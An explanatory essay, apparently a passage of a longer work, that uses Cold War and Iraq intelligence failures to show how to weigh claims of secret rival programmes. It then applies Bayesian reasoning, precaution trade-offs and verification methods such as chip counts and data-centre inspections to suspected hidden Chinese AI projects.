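Better sources corrected the mistake within about a year. American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the gap a hoax. In September 1961 a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the number of launchers then in place to between 10 and 25. It forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Soviet missile threat was real, but it came mainly from shorter-range missiles, not the long-range ones Americans had worried about. The estimate found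 that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

### Soviet germ weapons and Iraq

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme a few months before signing. Britain had proposed on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it from the treaty.

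About 65,000 people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Many of the sites also made medicines or veterinary products, and from outside they looked like ordinary laboratories or factories. In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons and that politics would weigh heavily against using them first.

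Western agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. American reports in the 1980s named at least seven military sites, but the CIA's own head of arms control thought such estimates often went beyond the evidence. The suspicion was right, although the case for it was weak. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described what he knew.

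On Iraq, the agencies made the opposite mistake. Their October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had mobile plants for making biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, written for the American president after the war, called these assessments "all wrong".

An earlier failure helped cause this one. In November 1990 the agencies thought that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer, and they were determined not to let Iraq fool them again. The commission found it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had hidden weapons, but this suspicion "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. Almost everything they believed about the mobile plants came from one informant,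 codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

### Why four famous cases are not a sample

Three of these four fears were false alarms, but that doesn't mean three in four such fears are false. People remember intelligence failures that led to a war or an arms race better than estimates that were roughly right, and a secret programme that nobody discovered can't appear on the list.

The record is incomplete even for known programmes. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that all Soviet-era documents on the offensive programme remain classified. Much of what outsiders know comes from defectors and former staff of the programme's civilian branch, who weren't told how the leadership made its decisions.

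The cases also concern weapons that governments built for themselves. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, sell their models to the public, so outsiders can test at least part of what they make. We can't use the four cases to estimate how likely a secret Chinese AI project is, but they show which mistakes analysts tend to make.

### Tools for testing a suspicion

The most useful habit is to write down at least two explanations and compare how well each fits the same evidence. Before the Iraq war, most American agencies thought that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes could have been used that way, but they had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. That match would be expected if the tubes were for rockets, but an odd coincidence if they were for centrifuges. When Iraq said that they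 were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by then no answer from Iraq could have changed their minds.

*The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, another chapter of the commission's report, found that analysts of biological weapons rarely tested alternative hypotheses systematically. It also found that the agencies overestimated Iraq's biological programme but didn't realise how ambitious al-Qaeda's was.

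It helps to make a prediction before the evidence arrives. In November 1958 a panel advising the CIA expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15, and it concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace. Someone who believes that China has a secret lead in AI could similarly predict, for example, that a Chinese model will overtake the best American ones by a given date.

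A second way to judge a claim is to look for mirror-imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks as we do. British and American officials assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not want biological ones, until Pasechnik showed they were wrong. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) lists a related comparison, of estimated Soviet programmes with planned American ones, among the causes of the scare.

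Comparing a rival with oneself is safer when the question is about engineering rather than intentions. CIA analysts asked American contractors what it takes to deploy missiles and worked out that a force of 500 might need up to half a million construction workers. The lack of any sign of such an effort was one of the best early clues that the force didn't exist. A Chinese laboratory also needs chips and electricity to train a large model, whatever its leaders want. But an American commission's wish for a Manhattan Project for AI doesn't show that China has one.

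A worst-case estimate describes the most a rival could do, which is useful for planning a defence but isn't a forecast. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Worst cases also tend to require several things to go wrong at once. If a secret AI project depended on four independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be about 6 per cent.

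Readers can also ask who gains from a claim. In a US estimate of August 1960, the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200. Parkinson and Potter write that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Army and Navy had interests too, yet they came closest to the truth. An interest is a reason to look for independent confirmation, but it doesn't show that a claim is false. Khrushchev also gained from belief in the missile gap, because he wanted other countries to think he had more missiles than he did.

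Confirmation has to come from a separate source. The WMD Commission warned that daily reports on the same topic can seem to confirm one another when they all come from one source. Ten articles that quote the same American official on Chinese AI are likewise only one piece of evidence.

### When does missing evidence count?

In June 1961 American analysts still had little evidence of deployed Soviet missiles. They wrote in their estimate that either the Soviets had deployed few missiles, or they had hidden them and the search was too incomplete to find them. The same two explanations are possible when someone looks for a secret AI laboratory and finds nothing.

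Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how to weigh the two. Let *p* be the probability of a secret project before the search, *a* the chance of finding no trace if the project exists, and *b* the chance of finding no trace if it doesn't. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the probability that a project exists is 10 per cent at first. A strong search would miss a real project 20 per cent of the time. If there is no project, the search finds nothing 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm the other 5 per cent.

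In a hypothetical group of 1,000 countries in this position, 100 have a secret project and 900 do not. The search finds no trace in 20 of the countries with a project and 855 of those without one. Of these 875 countries, 20 have a project, or about 2 per cent. If a weaker search missed 80 per cent of real projects, it would find no trace in 935 countries, and 80 of them, or about 9 per cent, would have a project.

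| Invented example | Strong search | Weak search |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 10%, find no trace | 2% | 9% |
| Start at 50%, find no trace | 17% | 46% |
| Start at 10%, find a trace | 64% | 31% |

The more likely a search was to find a programme, the more a lack of evidence counts against the claim that one exists. After a weak search, someone who already suspected a programme has good reason to keep most of that suspicion. Even a strong search that finds nothing can't completely rule a programme out, and a single trace doesn't prove that one exists.

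A lack of evidence is weak support at best for the existence of a hidden project, though people sometimes argue that it shows how well a rival hides things. In this example, it would raise the probability above 10 per cent only if a real project left no trace more than 95 per cent of the time, which is more often than a project that doesn't exist. Even perfect secrecy would raise it only to about 10.5 per cent. The commentator who suspects a secret AI programme beneath Beijing's military complex can fairly say that such a programme would hide its computers, which is a reason not to dismiss the idea but isn't evidence for it.

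The size of the suspected project also matters. According to the September 1961 estimate, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put missiles. If the Soviets had scattered 20 missile complexes at random and analysts could see half of the sites, the chance of missing all 20 would have been about one in a million, compared with one in two for a single complex. The true chance of missing a large force would be higher, because planners don't choose sites at random and can build elsewhere if they know which areas satellites cover. Still, a search that finds nothing is much stronger evidence against an AI project big enough to overtake America, which would need many chips and buildings, than against a small one.

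Missing evidence is least informative about safety checks. Suppose there is an even chance that a laboratory tests its models for serious dangers. If laboratories that run such tests keep the results secret nine times out of ten, finding no published results lowers the chance that this one tests only from 50 to 47 per cent. DeepSeek's failure to publish dangerous-capability results for V4 is therefore very weak evidence that it ran no tests. The same failure would be stronger evidence if it came from a company that usually publishes its results.

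### Does a small risk justify precaution?

A 2 per cent chance of a hidden project may be too high if the project could lead to catastrophe. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and the Allies had good reason to take a German bomb seriously in 1942 because they couldn't rule it out. A government likewise doesn't need proof of a secret Chinese AI project before it prepares for one.

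But the argument can support either racing, in case the rival is ahead, or slowing down, in case hurried development causes a disaster at home. Each precaution reduces one danger and may increase the other.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret project, if it exists, will certainly cause a catastrophe unless America races, in which case the chance falls to 50 per cent. Suppose also that racing adds two percentage points to the risk of an equally bad American accident. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the project exists, racing lowers the risk from the project by only one point, so it does more harm than good. If the chance is 9 per cent, racing lowers that risk by 4.5 points and is worth it. A better search for the project could therefore change the right decision, so paying for one is also a precaution.

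Racing can also bring about the carelessness that people fear. In simple models of a race, a false belief that a rival is careless can lead a developer to cut its own safety. The Soviet biological weapons programme may be a historical example. After President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, a double agent working for American agencies kept telling the Soviets that it continued in secret. Soviet officials seem to have expanded their production of anthrax because they believed this, according to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

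The effect was probably limited. Leitenberg told Congress two years later that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision to break the treaty. His two conclusions are compatible, since a false belief might have enlarged a programme that the Soviets would have run anyway. He also noted that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme between 1971 and 1992. After two decades of finding nothing, the Soviets should have begun to doubt that it existed.

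A policy of seeking a lead in AI as a precaution also needs a stopping point. Qian worries that fear of China will turn "get ahead first" into a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. If no lead is ever large enough, the policy will keep delaying the caution it was meant to make possible.

### What could inspectors check?

Inspections have exposed secret programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors gradually gathered enough evidence to make Iraq admit, in 1995, that it had produced biological weapons agents. Smithson describes visits by British and American experts to Soviet and Russian sites between 1991 and 1994. Staff had memorised cover stories and hidden whatever they could move, but the visitors still saw explosive test chambers and far more protective containment than the official account could explain. Their governments didn't press Moscow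 hard enough to make it close the programme.

Proposals for AI borrow from this kind of arms control. The table covers four methods.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country or company has | Chips that nobody registered | Published proposals |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether a site matches what its owner declared | Small, scattered or disguised sites | Published proposals, with experience from nuclear inspections |
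| Shared test results | Whether a particular model has dangerous abilities | The developer may have another, untested model | Some joint testing, but no agreed system between the US and China |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how the developer responded | Governments and companies can stay silent | A US–China channel agreed in principle, with no published thresholds for an alert |

To count chips, inspectors would record each one when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that such a chain of custody could work even if a developer spread its training over many small sites, a tactic that would make inspections for hidden data centres less effective. But this method would miss chips already smuggled into China, unless China declared them.

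Inspectors could compare a declared data centre with its building plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Cameras could show whether anyone moved or altered the chips. To find undeclared sites, inspectors could use satellite images, including infrared ones, and the records of companies that supply specialised equipment.

Electricity use is a less certain clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a government might be able to power a secret site without using the public grid. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a job that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 32 in three years.

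The same study rates human sources, such as spies and whistleblowers, as highly feasible and possibly ready within a year. The historical cases support this, since Penkovsky and Pasechnik each revealed things that outsiders had struggled for years to learn. But one source can also mislead a government, as Curveball did.

Little research exists on unusual hiding places for data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect underwater sites. It considers whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal them, and whether anyone could build them large enough for frontier training.

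Chip counts and inspections can show how large a project is, but not whether its developers are careful. Judging that would require access to the model or to the developer's test results. Foreign testers can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests. For a closed model, the developer could give testers access and publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, so the testers could later confirm which version they had tested. Neither method would reveal a better model that the developer had not disclosed.

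Incident reports are most convincing when they embarrass the country or company that makes them. A clean record is much weaker evidence, because accidents can be concealed. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. AI accidents that cross borders may be harder to hide, because the victims can report them too, as Hugging Face did.

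### A checklist applied to Amodei's warning

Seven questions help to test Amodei's claim that "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead:

1. What exactly does it say? It says that projects with party ties exist, that they are unpaced, and that they would overtake America after a long enough slowdown. It doesn't say that they are secret or have no safety checks at all.
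2. Would the evidence look different if the claim were false? For "unpaced", only partly, since American companies had themselves only just begun to promise that outsiders could check their pace.
3. How good was the search? Outsiders have tested public Chinese models fairly thoroughly. They know little about the companies' internal tests and almost nothing about military ones.
4. Is it a worst case presented as a forecast? To some extent. "Will pull ahead" assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep up their speed, although they would probably slow down with fewer new American models to follow.
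5. Does it assume that the rival thinks as we do? It assumes that these projects would use an American slowdown to take the lead. Many Chinese companies do want to compete at the frontier, but the government's AI Plus plan is mostly about spreading the use of AI.
6. Who gains from it? Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter chip controls. But Amodei was also asking his own company to slow down, which makes the warning somewhat more credible.
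7. Would the proposed response make sense if the claim were wrong? Amodei would let America slow down by as much as its lead. If Chinese laboratories are more careful than he thinks, or would slow down when American ones did, that limit is too strict and America would give up time it could have spent on safety.
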